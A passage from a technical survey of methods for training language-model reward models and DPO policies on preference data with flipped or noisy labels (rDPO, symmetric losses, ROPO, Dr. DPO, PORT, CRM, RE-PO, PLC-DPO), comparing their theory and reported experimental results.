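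This cancellation requires correct and flipped pairs to act on the same parts of the network. If the network learns a flipped pair as an isolated exception, correct pairs don't offset its update, and rDPO pushes the policy towards the wrong response harder than plain DPO does. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that rDPO makes more aggressive updates in the wrong direction on flipped pairs, but argue that correct pairs outnumber them. This argument is sound early in training but weakens over repeated passes, as the network starts to memorise pairs. The loss has no lower bound, which then encourages overfitting.

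The correction also makes the loss noisier. For a pair with reward difference h, random flips give the rDPO loss a variance of

ε(1 − ε) · h² / (1 − 2ε)²

which is 1/(1 − 2ε)² times the variance of the plain DPO loss at the same flip rate. Flips multiply the amount of data needed by the same factor. Chowdhury and colleagues point out that leaving out the division by 1 − 2ε keeps the variance bounded and does not move the minimum. But it shrinks the useful part of the gradient by the same proportion, so training still needs as many pairs to tell signal from noise.

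Their main theorem bounds how far the average true reward of the rDPO policy falls below that of the best policy. With n preference pairs and d adjustable parameters, the gap is at most of the order

√κ / (γβ(1 − 2ε)) · √(d/n)

Here κ is large if the starting policy rarely produces some kinds of response that other policies would produce. γ is the smallest slope of the logistic function over the reward differences that the policies can reach. The flip rate ε appears only in the term 1 − 2ε, so noise slows learning but doesn't prevent it.

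The theorem is narrower than the name "provably robust" suggests. It covers log-linear policies, which train only a last layer on top of fixed features. For full neural networks, the bound on the parameters contains a term that does not vanish as n grows. The theorem also assumes that the developer knows ε and that every pair's label is flipped with that probability. It bounds rDPO's error but does not show that plain DPO does worse, so the comparison rests on experiments.

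### Tests of rDPO

Chowdhury and colleagues built a task with a known true reward. They gave GPT-2 Large, a small early language model, the first 20 tokens of IMDb film reviews and had it write four continuations of each. The true reward was a sentiment classifier's score, which was higher for more positive reviews. They kept only pairs of continuations whose scores differed by more than 0.1, used 10,000 of these pairs for training and flipped 40% of the labels.

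After 1,000 steps on the flipped labels, rDPO reached an average reward of 0.99, the same as plain DPO with clean labels. Plain DPO on the flipped labels reached 0.88, and cDPO, which uses label smoothing, reached 0.83. IPO, which replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared loss, reached 0.82, and SLiC, which uses a hinge loss, reached 0.90. In a separate run, Chowdhury and colleagues trained reward models on the flipped labels and then optimised policies against them with PPO. The ordinary loss gave 0.78. Label smoothing, which had hurt DPO on the same task, raised this to 0.87, and the corrected loss raised it to 0.94.

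The conditions were almost ideal for the correction. The flips were uniform, as the derivation assumes. Four continuations make six pairs, so the same text appears in several comparisons, and correct labels on some can counteract a wrong label on another. Training for 1,000 steps of 16 pairs covered the data only 1.6 times, which left the model little time to memorise anything.

The HH-RLHF dialogues were a harder test, because nobody knows their flip rate. Chowdhury and colleagues tried values of ε from 0.1 to 0.4 and found that 0.1 worked best. With Llama-2-7B as the policy and GPT-4 as the judge, they report that training raised the policy's win rate against the dataset's chosen responses by 51.2% for rDPO, 45.8% for DPO and 39.2% for cDPO. The methods ranked in the same order with GPT-2 Large as the policy and a different judge.

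The best ε is well below the 25 to 30% noise that Im and Li assume for this dataset. Real errors may be rarer than that, or too unlike uniform flips for the full correction to fit. Larger values of ε may also be harmful in themselves, because the constant push in the rDPO gradient rises from 0.125 at ε = 0.1 to 0.75 at ε = 0.3. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but it suggests tuning ε rather than setting it to an estimate of the noise rate.

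### Losses that do not need the flip rate

A symmetric loss avoids the problem of estimating ε. In the classification notation used earlier, with y as the true label, a loss ℓ(y·g) is symmetric if ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) equals a constant K for every z. Let R be its average on the true labels. A flip replaces ℓ(y·g) by ℓ(−y·g), which equals K − ℓ(y·g). The average on the recorded labels is therefore

(1 − ε) · R + ε · (K − R) = (1 − 2ε) · R + εK

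For any ε below one half, this is R multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. Both averages therefore rank reward models in the same order, and the same reward model minimises both. Brendan van Rooyen and colleagues proved this for classifiers in 2015. Nishimori and colleagues extended it to class-dependent noise in preferences, using the equivalence with uniform noise described earlier.

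The logistic loss does not meet the symmetry condition. Its values at z and −z add up to 1.39 when z = 0 but to about 10 when z = 10, so flipped labels add a penalty on large reward differences. The simplest symmetric loss is the unhinged loss, 1 − z. As ε approaches one half, the rDPO loss before division by 1 − 2ε approaches −h/2, which has the same minimiser as the unhinged loss. Like the rDPO loss, the unhinged loss has no lower bound. The sigmoid loss, 1/(1 + eᶻ), and the ramp loss, a straight slope with flat ends, are both symmetric and bounded. Nishimori and colleagues use these losses in DPO and call the method SymPO.

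Symmetric losses do not preserve reward sizes. If 55% of careful annotators would prefer w, the logistic loss is lowest at a reward difference of 0.2, and if 95% would, it is lowest at 2.9. The sigmoid loss, which is symmetric, keeps falling as the difference grows in both cases. Nishimori and colleagues prove that ordering the rewards correctly is enough for policy improvement, meaning the trained policy earns a higher average true reward than the reference policy. But RLHF weighs reward against the KL penalty, so without correct reward sizes it is not guaranteed to find the best trade-off. Their proof also assumes unlimited data and errors that do not depend on the content of the responses.

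Bounded losses also make it hard to correct a policy that is badly mistaken. In the gradient table, when the policy gives the recorded label a probability of only 0.05, the sigmoid loss has a weight of 0.05, compared with 0.95 for DPO. The small weight protects the policy when the label is wrong, but it also keeps the policy from learning much when the label is right. Forward correction has a similar problem, although its weights on such pairs are somewhat larger. Generalised cross-entropy, which also gives less weight to labels to which the model assigns low probability, did not help when a weaker model supplied the labels.

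Nishimori and colleagues first tested the losses on pairs of handwritten digits, where the larger digit had the higher reward. They drew labels from the Bradley-Terry model, flipped some of them and trained a small image network for 100 passes over 10,000 pairs. The table gives the percentage of test pairs in which the network scored the larger digit higher.

| Loss | No flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
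|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 89.8 | 73.9 | 58.3 |
| Unhinged | 77.7 | 74.0 | 61.6 |
| Ramp | 92.2 | 86.8 | 70.8 |
| Sigmoid | 91.2 | 85.6 | 68.8 |

With the bounded symmetric losses, accuracy fell far less than with the logistic loss, but it still fell by more than 20 points when 40% of the labels were flipped. This is because the theorem concerns the minimum of the average loss over unlimited data, and these networks were trained on each noisy label 100 times. Symmetry alone does not make a loss good to train with, since the unhinged loss satisfies the same theorem and did worst on clean labels.

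The language-model experiments used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, fine-tuned for one pass over 20,000 pairs from HH-RLHF and, separately, from UltraFeedback. GPT-4o-mini compared each policy's answers with reference answers. On UltraFeedback with 40% of preference labels flipped, the policy trained with the sigmoid loss won 60.7% of comparisons, and the one trained with plain DPO won 55.5%. On HH-RLHF the figures were 82.1% and 79.6%.

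The sigmoid loss also led without added flips, by 3.0 points on UltraFeedback and 1.3 on HH-RLHF. On UltraFeedback, that is more than half of its lead at 40% flips. Errors already in the datasets might explain the lead without added flips, but so might β, which was 0.1 for every method although the losses respond to it differently. The significance tests used ten random seeds that varied only the generation of answers, so they do not cover differences between training runs.

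Plain DPO lost only about five points between no flips and 40% flips, and rDPO recovered none of that even though Nishimori and colleagues gave it the true flip rate. It stayed within half a point of plain DPO at every noise level on both datasets. The gradients in the table may explain why. At the start of training p is 0.5 for every pair, so the gradients of DPO, cDPO and rDPO differ only by a constant factor, which optimisers such as Adam largely cancel. The three losses behave differently only once the policy clearly separates the responses, and one pass over 20,000 pairs may be too short for that.

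### Partial protection: ROPO and Dr. DPO

Robust preference optimisation (ROPO), which Xize Liang and colleagues proposed in 2024, mixes a symmetric loss with the ordinary one:

α · σ(−h) + γ · L(w, l)

The first term is the sigmoid loss, and the second keeps some gradient on pairs that the policy gets badly wrong. With α = 2 and γ = 0.1, a pair at p = 0.05 has a weight of 0.19, about four times its weight under the sigmoid loss alone and a fifth of its weight under DPO. However, the mixture is no longer exactly symmetric, so flipped labels shift its minimum slightly, and it adds two settings to choose.

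The full method also filters out suspicious pairs and adds new ones by rejection sampling. Nishimori and colleagues tested only the loss, which isolates its effect but may understate how well the full method works. With 40% of the labels flipped, the loss had a 58.4% win rate on UltraFeedback, between plain DPO and the sigmoid loss, as expected from its formula.

Dr. DPO, by Junkang Wu and colleagues (2024), changes how the losses of different pairs combine. Its name refers to distributionally robust optimisation, which trains a model to do well on a range of datasets close to the observed one. Dr. DPO replaces the average loss by

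−τ · log(average of exp(−L(w, l)/τ))

where τ is a positive constant. The gradient is a weighted average over pairs, and each pair's weight is proportional to exp(−L/τ). High-loss pairs therefore count for less, and as τ grows the method returns to plain DPO. This is the reverse of the usual worst-case approach, which gives the hardest examples more weight.

At τ = 1, exp(−L) equals p, so the formula becomes the negative logarithm of the average p. Minimising this also minimises the average sigmoid loss, which is 1 − p for each pair. Dr. DPO with τ = 1 therefore has the same minimiser as SymPO with the sigmoid loss, and it shares that loss's weakness on correctly labelled pairs that the policy gets wrong.

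### Label smoothing and soft labels

cDPO gives every pair the same softened target. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) gives each pair its own, a soft label p̂ that estimates the chance that one response is better. The labels came from PaLM 2-L, a Google language model, through the probabilities it assigned to the answers "(1)" and "(2)" in both orders. The paper compares three ways of using them. Plain DPO rounds p̂ to a hard label. cDPO takes p̂ as the target. The paper's own method, GDPO, multiplies the reward difference inside the DPO loss by 2p̂ − 1, so pairs near 50% contribute almost nothing.

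In the noise test, a smaller model, PaLM 2-XS, learned to write step-by-step plans for everyday goals such as seeing a film. A version of PaLM 2-L judged these plans against those written by PaLM 2-L. The table shows the win rates in per cent. The starting model's win rate was 47.7 per cent.

| Added flips | DPO, hard labels | cDPO, soft labels | GDPO, soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.2 | 76.0 | 85.5 |
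| 10% | 83.0 | 73.4 | 84.3 |
| 20% | 81.5 | 71.7 | 82.8 |
| 30% | 79.6 | 70.6 | 81.1 |

At 10% flips, cDPO is almost ten points below plain DPO, but the gap was already 7.2 points without any added flips. Most of it therefore reflects how cDPO handled many moderately confident labels, rather than how it handled errors. The two columns also use different label types, so equal flip rates don't mean equal damage. A flip turns a hard label of 1 into 0, but a soft label of 0.7 into 0.3. GDPO is ahead at every flip rate, but its advantage doesn't come from greater resistance to noise, since it lost 4.4 points between no flips and 30% flips while plain DPO lost 3.6. Each setting had one training run.

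The distribution of the soft labels also affected the results. When the same paper used the original response pairs from three standard datasets, most soft labels were close to 50% or above 95%, and cDPO scored within about one point of plain DPO in comparisons with PaLM 2-L.

The paper attributes cDPO's weak results to a mismatch between predicting preferences and generating text. In a toy problem with 100 possible actions, the training data had one peak among low-reward actions and another among high-reward ones. cDPO fitted the preference probabilities accurately, but its policy still peaked highest in the low-reward region. Plain DPO exaggerated the reward differences enough to move the highest peak to the high-reward region. On the planning task, cDPO had the best average accuracy at predicting which of two plans the AI judge preferred, but it wrote worse plans.

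This agrees with the film-review experiment, in which smoothing helped the reward model and hurt DPO. A softer target can make a reward model's scores more accurate, but in DPO it also limits how far the policy moves from the reference policy. A lower β might have compensated for that limit. The paper used β = 0.1 for both DPO and cDPO, and 0.3 for GDPO on this task after comparing several values, so an unsuitable β may have hurt cDPO's results as well as its loss function.

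### The 2026 comparison and token-level weights

In the newest comparison, Zhu and colleagues tested their token-level method, PORT, against these losses. They flipped 30% of the labels in AlpacaFarm, an instruction-following benchmark that uses a large preference model in place of human judgement, and in the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF. The table shows each method's win rate minus plain DPO's, in percentage points, alongside the results of Nishimori and colleagues at the same flip rate.

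| Test, with 30% flips | cDPO | rDPO | Dr. DPO | ROPO loss | Sigmoid loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nishimori and colleagues, HH-RLHF | −0.9 | −0.5 | not tested | +1.3 | +2.4 |
| Nishimori and colleagues, UltraFeedback | −1.6 | −0.4 | not tested | +4.0 | +5.8 |
| Zhu and colleagues, AlpacaFarm, LLaMA2-7B | +3.7 | +5.3 | +4.8 | not tested | not tested |
| Zhu and colleagues, AlpacaFarm, Qwen3-4B | +0.6 | +4.1 | +6.2 | not tested | not tested |
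| Zhu and colleagues, HH-RLHF (harmless) | +5.0 | +5.8 | +6.7 | not tested | not tested |

Results for rDPO and cDPO differ between studies, probably partly because the noise did different amounts of damage. When the share of flipped labels in HH-RLHF rose from 20% to 40%, plain DPO lost 5.9 points in the tests by Zhu and colleagues but only 2.2 in those by Nishimori and colleagues, so a correction had less damage to repair in the second study. The studies also used different base models, judges and training set-ups, so the cause is still uncertain. Results are more consistent for losses that give less weight to contradicted labels. The sigmoid loss, the ROPO loss and Dr. DPO all beat plain DPO in every test in the table, though the sigmoid loss and Dr. DPO may be nearly the same method.

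On HH-RLHF, Zhu and colleagues also report the share of responses that a separate safety model judged safe. Across methods, this share is closely correlated with the win rate, and methods with equal shares have nearly equal win rates, so the two measures together provide little more evidence than one.

PORT scored highest on most measures. On AlpacaFarm with LLaMA2-7B, its win rate was 67.6%, compared with 56.8% for plain DPO. It is based on the idea that one label can be misleading for some tokens in a response and not others. For example, in a pair about Australia's capital, the answer "Sydney, as it is the largest city" contains one serious error and several harmless words. All the losses above treat such a response as a unit.

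PORT multiplies the contribution of each token position t to h by a weight:

weight = 1.5 · exp(−0.3 · (F(rejected token at t) − F(chosen token at t)))

F is a token's percentile rank among all tokens in the batch, ordered by the probability the policy gives them. If the policy gives the rejected token a much higher probability than the chosen one, that position gets less weight. The rule approximates an ideal weight that falls exponentially with the product of the flip probability and the size of the token's gradient. Zhu and colleagues derive this ideal weight by minimising an upper bound on the error that noise adds to the gradient. The approximation is loose, since the difference in rank had a correlation of 0.45 with the quantity it replaces, measured over 8,752 tokens. The method also compares tokens by position, although the fifth word of one response has no particular relation to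 the fifth word of another.

Percentile ranks differ by at most 1, so PORT's weights lie between 1.11 and 2.02, and the method never comes close to ignoring a token. All the weights exceed 1, which has much the same effect as raising β by about half. The main comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from weighting some tokens more than others and how much comes from this change of scale.

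The theory behind PORT also indicates when any reweighting of this kind should help. For uniform flips, Zhu and colleagues' condition is that ε exceeds the average probability the policy gives to the wrong response in clean pairs. The condition fails at the start of training, when this probability is one half and down-weighting removes more correct signal than noise. It holds later, once the policy separates most clean pairs and flipped labels dominate the gradient. Although the condition is sufficient rather than necessary, it matches the early-learning pattern in image classifiers.

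Other fine-grained variants have less support. *Inducing Robustness in a 2-dimensional Direct Preference Optimisation Paradigm* (Shashidhar, Ritik and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of DPO that splits responses into segments and scores each one. It gives an rDPO-style correction for flipped pairs but tests a different remedy, which adds random errors to the segment scores during training. When the scores were noisy, this remedy raised the evaluation win rate from 37.2% to 45.6%, still below the 58.9% for plain DPO without segments or added noise. Zhu and colleagues also list wDPO, a variant that uses Winsorising (capping extreme values instead of discarding them), among their baselines, but their main comparison gives no score for it.

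Zhu and colleagues repeated their HH-RLHF test with 40% noise that falls mostly on close pairs. Dr. DPO's win rate fell to 58.5%, from 61.8% under uniform flips, and PORT's fell to 62.5% from 65.9%. Plain DPO stayed at about 53.5%, so both methods still helped, but by roughly three points less. In this test the error rate varies from pair to pair, which breaks the assumption of a constant ε on which rDPO and the proof for symmetric losses depend.

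## Can a model find the mislabelled preferences in its own training data?

Sample selection has no correct labels to check against, so it relies on the predictions of models trained on the same noisy data. In experiments where researchers deliberately flipped some labels, these predictions help locate the wrong labels. But they only partly separate wrong labels from correct ones, and a correct label on a difficult pair can look just like a wrong one.

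### The small-loss rule

The basic method treats a low training loss as a sign that a label is correct. Networks learn shared patterns first and memorise exceptions later, so early in training the examples with wrong labels tend to have the highest loss. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), a study of simulated robots, uses this reasoning to apply the method to preference labels.

For a preference pair, the loss is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the recorded label. The loss is 0.05 when p is 0.95 and 3.0 when p is 0.05. Since there are only two possible labels, a high loss means that the model favours the response the annotator rejected. Treating high-loss pairs as mislabelled is therefore only as reliable as the model's judgement on pairs where it disagrees with the annotator.

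Suppose a reward model picks the better response in 70% of pairs, and its mistakes are unrelated to the label flips. The table shows what happens if a developer drops or reverses every label that the model disagrees with.

| Flip rate | Pairs where model and label agree | Correct labels among these | Wrong labels among the other pairs | Correct labels in the dataset after reversing the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
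| 20% | 62% | 90% | 37% | 70% |
| 40% | 54% | 78% | 61% | 70% |

Dropping the pairs where the model disagrees with the label leaves cleaner labels at both flip rates. Reversing their labels instead replaces every label in the dataset with the model's prediction, which helps only if the model is more accurate than the labels. At a flip rate of 20%, reversing would make the dataset worse, so a method should reverse labels only where the model is very confident. However, dropping also removes the correctly labelled pairs that the model gets wrong, which are the ones it had most to learn from.

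### Two models instead of one

A single model that selects its own training data tends to reinforce its own mistakes. If it keeps a mislabelled pair, training lowers the loss on that pair, so the label looks more likely to be correct the next time the model selects data. Co-teaching, a 2018 method for image classifiers, therefore trains two networks from different random starts. In each batch, each network picks the examples with the lowest loss, and the other network trains on them. The networks keep all examples at first, then gradually reduce the share to about one minus the noise rate, before they start to memorise the wrong labels. A mislabelled example that one network selects may still have a high loss in the other, because the two make different mistakes. This protection weakens as the networks become more alike.

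Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Two Minds Better Than One*, use nearly the same exchange for reward models and call it Collaborative Reward Modeling (CRM). They first trained a reward model on HH-RLHF for several epochs (passes over the data) and tracked the loss on each pair. Most pairs had a low, stable loss. Some had a high loss and low accuracy, and others had an unstable loss and almost random predictions. Many of the unstable pairs contained responses that people found hard to tell apart. A policy did better when its reward model was trained on only the most reliable half of the pairs rather than on all of them.

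CRM has four steps:

1. Before each epoch, sort the pairs by reward difference, largest first, so that training moves from easy comparisons to hard ones. Zhang and colleagues say that this curriculum also keeps the two models at a similar level.
2. In each batch, have both models compute σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) for every pair.
3. Let each model select the pairs with the highest values, keeping a share of 1 − ε, where ε is an estimate of the flip rate.
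4. Train each model on the pairs that the other one selected.

Zhang and colleagues call the exchange in steps 2 to 4 "peer review". They trained Llama-3.2-3B reward models for two epochs with 0%, 20% or 40% of the labels flipped. The table gives the percentage accuracy of models trained on HH-RLHF. RewardBench is a separate benchmark of response pairs on chat, safety and reasoning.

| Added flips | HH-RLHF test, standard | HH-RLHF test, CRM | RewardBench, standard | RewardBench, CRM |
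|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.1 | 72.4 | 66.5 | 77.6 |
| 20% | 66.5 | 70.4 | 65.8 | 76.2 |
| 40% | 60.0 | 61.1 | 64.4 | 74.4 |

The paper's headline result is a gain of 9.94 points on RewardBench at 40% flips. But the gain was larger without added flips, at 11.1 points, so the gain at 40% can't come mainly from removing the added flips. CRM may be removing errors that were already in HH-RLHF, or the model may benefit from seeing easy pairs first and skipping hard ones, whether or not their labels are wrong. On HH-RLHF's own test set, the gain shrank from 4.3 points without added flips to 1.1 points at 40%.

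The gain with 40% of labels flipped is also uneven. Accuracy rose from 72.5% to 86.2% on reasoning and from 81.4% to 85.2% on ordinary chat, but fell from 44.1% to 34.9% on difficult chat and from 71.2% to 68.9% on safety. If all four categories counted equally, the overall gain would be only 1.5 points. The headline gain understates how much the losses on safety and difficult chat matter for alignment.

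Zhang and colleagues also tested a version in which each model filtered its own data. It did worse than the full method, which supports using two models. But in the main experiments both models start from the same language model and see the same batches, so they probably share any mistakes that come from pretraining. Neither model can correct those shared mistakes in the other.

The reward models trained with CRM also produced better policies. On HH-RLHF's helpfulness prompts, with no added flips, the policy trained with CRM beat the reference answers 44% of the time and lost 14% of the time, while the policy trained with a standard reward model won 32% and lost 25%. In a separate simulation, Zhang and colleagues trained policies against reward models that had learned from clean labels or from labels with 30% flipped, and used a larger reward model's scores as a stand-in for true quality.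 Those scores kept rising with the clean labels but fell late in training with the flipped ones. This is more direct evidence than the 20-step experiments by Pan and colleagues that label noise contributes to reward overoptimisation.

### Scoring the pairs before training

Earlier methods scored the data before training the final model. In *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) scored the HH-RLHF pairs with the ten reward models described earlier. Each pair's score is the average reward difference between the chosen and rejected responses, which they call preference strength (μ here). They sorted the pairs by μ and trained a new reward model on each tenth of the data.

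Models trained on either of the two lowest tenths scored below 50% on the validation set, so they had learned roughly the opposite of the usual preference. Models trained on either of the next two tenths scored about 50%, and the remaining tenths produced useful models. The highest tenth did not produce the best model, because the model quickly overfitted to these easy pairs.

Wang and colleagues proposed three ways to use the scores:

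- Reverse the labels with the lowest μ.
- Replace each label with the soft label σ(μ). The pair with the reply "That's a tough one" has μ = −5.86 and gets a soft label of 0.003, which almost reverses it. A pair of equally good questions about a running routine has μ near zero and gets 0.50.
- Subtract μ from the reward difference inside the logistic loss, so that the model must separate clear pairs by a wider margin.

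Reversing or softening the labels reduced the damage from the lowest-scoring pairs. The method requires ten extra reward models. Averaging their scores removes some of the randomness in a single model's scores, but not the mistakes that all ten share.

*Perplexity-aware Correction for Robust Alignment with Noisy Preferences* (2024) introduces PerpCorrect, which detects and corrects wrong labels by comparing the perplexities of the two responses in each pair. Perplexity measures how unlikely a text is under a language model. If the chosen response has a much higher perplexity than the rejected one under a well-aligned model, the label is suspect. The model must already be partly aligned, because an ordinary language model's perplexity mostly reflects how predictable the wording is.

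### Estimating the probability that a label is wrong

A developer can also avoid an all-or-nothing decision and calculate how likely each label is to be correct. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, do this with expectation-maximisation, an old statistical method that alternates between estimating hidden facts and updating a model. The hidden fact here is whether each label is right. Let η be the annotator's reliability, meaning the share of labels that are right, and let p again be the model's probability for the recorded label. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the label is correct:

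w = ηp / (ηp + (1 − η)(1 − p))

For every pair in a batch, RE-PO computes w, the probability that the label is correct, and trains the policy with w as a soft label. It then moves η, its estimate of how often labels are correct, towards the batch's average w. Let p be the probability the model gives to the labelled preference. With η = 0.9, w is 0.90 when p is 0.50, 0.32 when p is 0.05 and 0.08 when p is 0.01. RE-PO treats a label as more likely wrong than right only when p is below 1 − η, which is 0.1 here.

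When RE-PO uses the DPO loss, its gradient weight towards the recorded winner is w − p. Substituting the formula for w gives

w − p = (2η − 1) · p(1 − p) / (ηp + (1 − η)(1 − p))

This is the weight for forward correction in the previous section's gradient table, with ε = 1 − η. RE-PO is therefore forward correction with a flip rate that it estimates during training. When η is above one half, a low w still moves the policy towards the recorded label, only much more weakly, because the algorithm recomputes w before every update and w always exceeds p. This contradicts Cao and colleagues' statement that a low w turns training towards the opposite label.

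Cao and colleagues tested RE-PO on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model compares answers with reference answers. With DPO, RE-PO raised the length-adjusted win rate from 28.5% to 35.5% on Mistral-7B and from 40.8% to 44.1% on Llama-3-8B. rDPO scored 28.1% on Mistral-7B and 37.3% on Llama-3-8B. RE-PO also improved three other preference losses on both models, although label smoothing scored higher in two of the eight combinations of loss and model. The gain with DPO on Mistral-7B was smaller, between 1.6 and 4.9 points, at the seven other values they tried for the initial reliability or its update speed.

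Cao and colleagues also prove that the estimate of η converges to the true reliability, but only with unlimited data and a model that already predicts the true preference probabilities, which would not need the correction. When they added label flips to UltraFeedback, using GPT-4o's labels as the truth, the estimates followed the true reliability closely. They acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could assign high confidence to wrong labels.

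*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) adds a third possibility, that neither response is clearly better. For each pair, it takes the difference in implied reward, subtracts a running average and divides by a running standard deviation. A high result counts as evidence that the label is clean, a low one that it is flipped, and one near zero that the pair is a tie. The method uses this evidence to set three weights, which add up to one, on the ordinary DPO loss, the DPO loss with the label reversed, and a loss that discourages any large difference in implied reward. Training starts with plain DPO and gradually phases in the correction, which counts most for pairs where one weight dominates.

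With 20% of labels flipped, the average weight on "flipped" was 0.47 for the flipped pairs and 0.20 for the rest. A randomly chosen flipped pair had a higher weight than a randomly chosen unflipped one 73.1% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. If the weights in both groups followed bell curves of equal width, flagging the top 20% of pairs would catch only about 42% of the flips, and most flagged pairs would have correct labels.

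The weights don't estimate the flip rate either. In a test that added flips to hard pairs, the average weight on "flipped" was 0.27 with 5% of labels flipped and 0.47 with 30%. Because the method compares every pair with the current average, some pairs will look flipped even in a clean dataset. Cho and colleagues therefore describe the weights as guides for training, not as an audit of the labels.

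Imperfect detection was still useful, as PLC-DPO's average win rate against plain DPO was 59.0%. This fell to 51.6% without the option to reverse labels and to 48.9% without the gradual start, so correcting too early gave slightly worse results than plain DPO.

Cho and colleagues' larger comparison covers 57 combinations of training set, model and benchmark, with a reward model as the judge. PLC-DPO had an average win rate of 60.5% against plain DPO. RE-PO averaged 49.2%, so it brought no benefit, contrary to Cao and colleagues' results. The two groups disagree even on Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, which both tested. However, Cao and colleagues started from instruction-tuned models and trained them on responses the models had generated. Cho and colleagues started from less developed models, trained them on existing response pairs, and used one fixed recipe for each method. RE-PO may need a stronger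 starting model or more tuning, but neither group tested this. Each group also found its own method best.

### How large is the gap after one epoch?

*Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels* (Qu, Li and Yuan, 2026) uses a small extra network to weight each preference pair. The network's inputs are the difference and the sum of the two responses' implied rewards. To train it without clean labels, Qu and colleagues translate prompts into Chinese and back, and assume that the better response should stay the same. They take a trial training step on weighted pairs, then test whether the policy prefers the same response for the original and back-translated prompts. Pairs that improve this agreement gain weight. The test measures consistency rather than correctness, so a policy that always prefers the longer response would pass it.

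The experiment also directly measures how well training separates wrong labels from correct ones in a single epoch. Qu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on Reddit summaries (TL;DR) and Anthropic's dialogues (HH), with some preference labels flipped at random. The last column, calculated from their averages, gives the share of the total weight that still falls on flipped pairs.

| Data | Flip rate | Mean weight, unflipped | Mean weight, flipped | Flipped share of total weight |
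|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | 20% | 0.72 | 0.33 | 10% |
| TL;DR | 30% | 0.69 | 0.39 | 20% |
| TL;DR | 40% | 0.56 | 0.41 | 33% |
| HH | 20% | 0.54 | 0.39 | 15% |
| HH | 30% | 0.54 | 0.40 | 24% |
| HH | 40% | 0.52 | 0.50 | 39% |

At best, the weights halved the effective noise rate. On the dialogues with 40% of labels flipped, they hardly changed it. Bai and colleagues' image classifiers did far better, even with 50% uniform noise. Preference data is harder partly because it has only two classes, and partly because people often disagree about which response is better.

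The policy trained with these weights still won more comparisons against plain DPO than it lost in all six settings, including the one where the weights barely differed, so some of the benefit must come from something other than detection. A simpler variant uses p itself as the weight. Multiplied by DPO's own weight of 1 − p, this gives p(1 − p), the gradient of the sigmoid loss. The learned weights did better than this fixed rule in four of the six settings and about the same in the other two. But in every setting the fixed rule achieved roughly three quarters or more of their lead over plain DPO, measured as wins minus losses. Much of the benefit is therefore available from a symmetric loss, without training an extra network.

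Training for a single epoch both helps and hurts the small-loss rule. The model hasn't yet trained on a pair when its loss is first computed, so it can't have memorised the label, and the loss is a fair test. But early in training the model has learned little, and DPO starts with p = 0.5 for every pair, so the first losses can't be used to tell correct labels from wrong ones, and those pairs aren't repeated later.

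Delaying correction made little difference to detection in PLC-DPO. When Cho and colleagues extended the initial period of plain DPO from 7% to 30% of training, the 73.1% figure rose only to 73.4%, although the average win rate on three benchmarks improved from 71.0% to 73.6%. Detection in that experiment was probably limited by the model's ability to judge responses, not by when correction began.

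### Scarce labels and changing data

Language-model developers can often use tens of thousands of preference pairs that they collected before training. In robot control, people instead compare short clips of behaviour while the robot is still learning. Cheng and colleagues argue that noisy-label methods are hard to use there because the model has few labels from which to learn the common pattern. The robot's behaviour also keeps changing, which breaks the assumption that all examples come from the same source, so a high loss may mean only that the behaviour is new.

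RIME adapts the small-loss rule to these conditions. When losses vary widely, it raises the loss threshold for keeping a label, especially early in training. It reverses a label only when the model gives it a probability below 0.1%. It starts training the reward model before the first preference labels arrive, because early selection errors accumulate.

The results support the concern about scarce labels. With 30% of labels wrong, an agent trained with RIME pressed a button successfully in 38.8% of attempts after 10,000 labels and in 80.0% after 20,000. With 20,000 labels, RIME still did better than a simpler method that drops the pairs with the highest loss (74.1%), label smoothing (27.8%) and the uncorrected method (22.0%). Scarce labels and change weaken selection, but in these experiments they weakened other noisy-label methods at least as much.

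The same problem arises in RLHF when developers collect new comparisons as the policy changes. A reward model trained on the old comparisons could have a high loss on comparisons of responses in a new style, and a fixed loss threshold would then discard the labels most useful for improving the model.

### Wrong labels, hard comparisons and rare preferences

A high loss can also come from a pair that is hard to judge, so ties can look mislabelled. Cho and colleagues used a policy trained on clean data to score a dataset in which 30% of the pairs were exact ties. The average weight on "flipped" was 0.19 for the ties and 0.13 for the other pairs. This weight even separated ties from other pairs slightly better than the weight PLC-DPO uses for ties.

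Rare preferences can also be mistaken for labelling errors. In one HH-RLHF pair that Zhang and colleagues give as an example of likely noise, a user asks for a good place to hide evidence. The chosen response offers advice and the rejected one refuses. The label may be a mistake, but an annotator asked to choose the more helpful reply could also have chosen it deliberately. When models trained on the lowest-scoring HH-RLHF pairs score below 50% on the validation set, those pairs contradict the majority, but a consistent minority view would produce the same result as labelling errors. A method that reverses such labels can therefore remove the minority view from the data while appearing to correct mistakes.

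Tests with random flips can't show how often this happens, because many of the flips fall on easy pairs, where a reversed label is easiest to find. A better test would be to have several careful annotators rejudge real pairs with a high loss.

Filtering can also do harm when most labels are correct. *ROPO* (2024) combines the noise-tolerant loss described earlier with a filter that keeps a limited number of examples. When Cho and colleagues trained models on Nectar-60k, a relatively clean preference dataset, ROPO won only 25.9% of comparisons with plain DPO. With 30% of the labels flipped, it won 69.3%. Part of that rise occurred because plain DPO got worse when trained on the same flipped labels. But ROPO won 59.6% on UltraFeedback without added flips, so a low noise rate alone doesn't explain its poor result on Nectar-60k.

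## What happens when some comparisons are mislabelled more often than others?

Under instance-dependent noise, annotators mislabel hard pairs more often than easy ones, so a correction that uses a single flip rate for the whole dataset corrects the easy pairs too much and the hard pairs too little. For example, if half the pairs are easy, with a flip rate of 5%, and half are hard, with a flip rate of 35%, a developer who knows only the average corrects every pair for a rate of 20%.

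| | Easy pairs | Hard pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a careful annotator picks the better response | 95% | 75% |
| Flip rate | 5% | 35% |
| Recorded labels that favour the better response | 90.5% | 57.5% |
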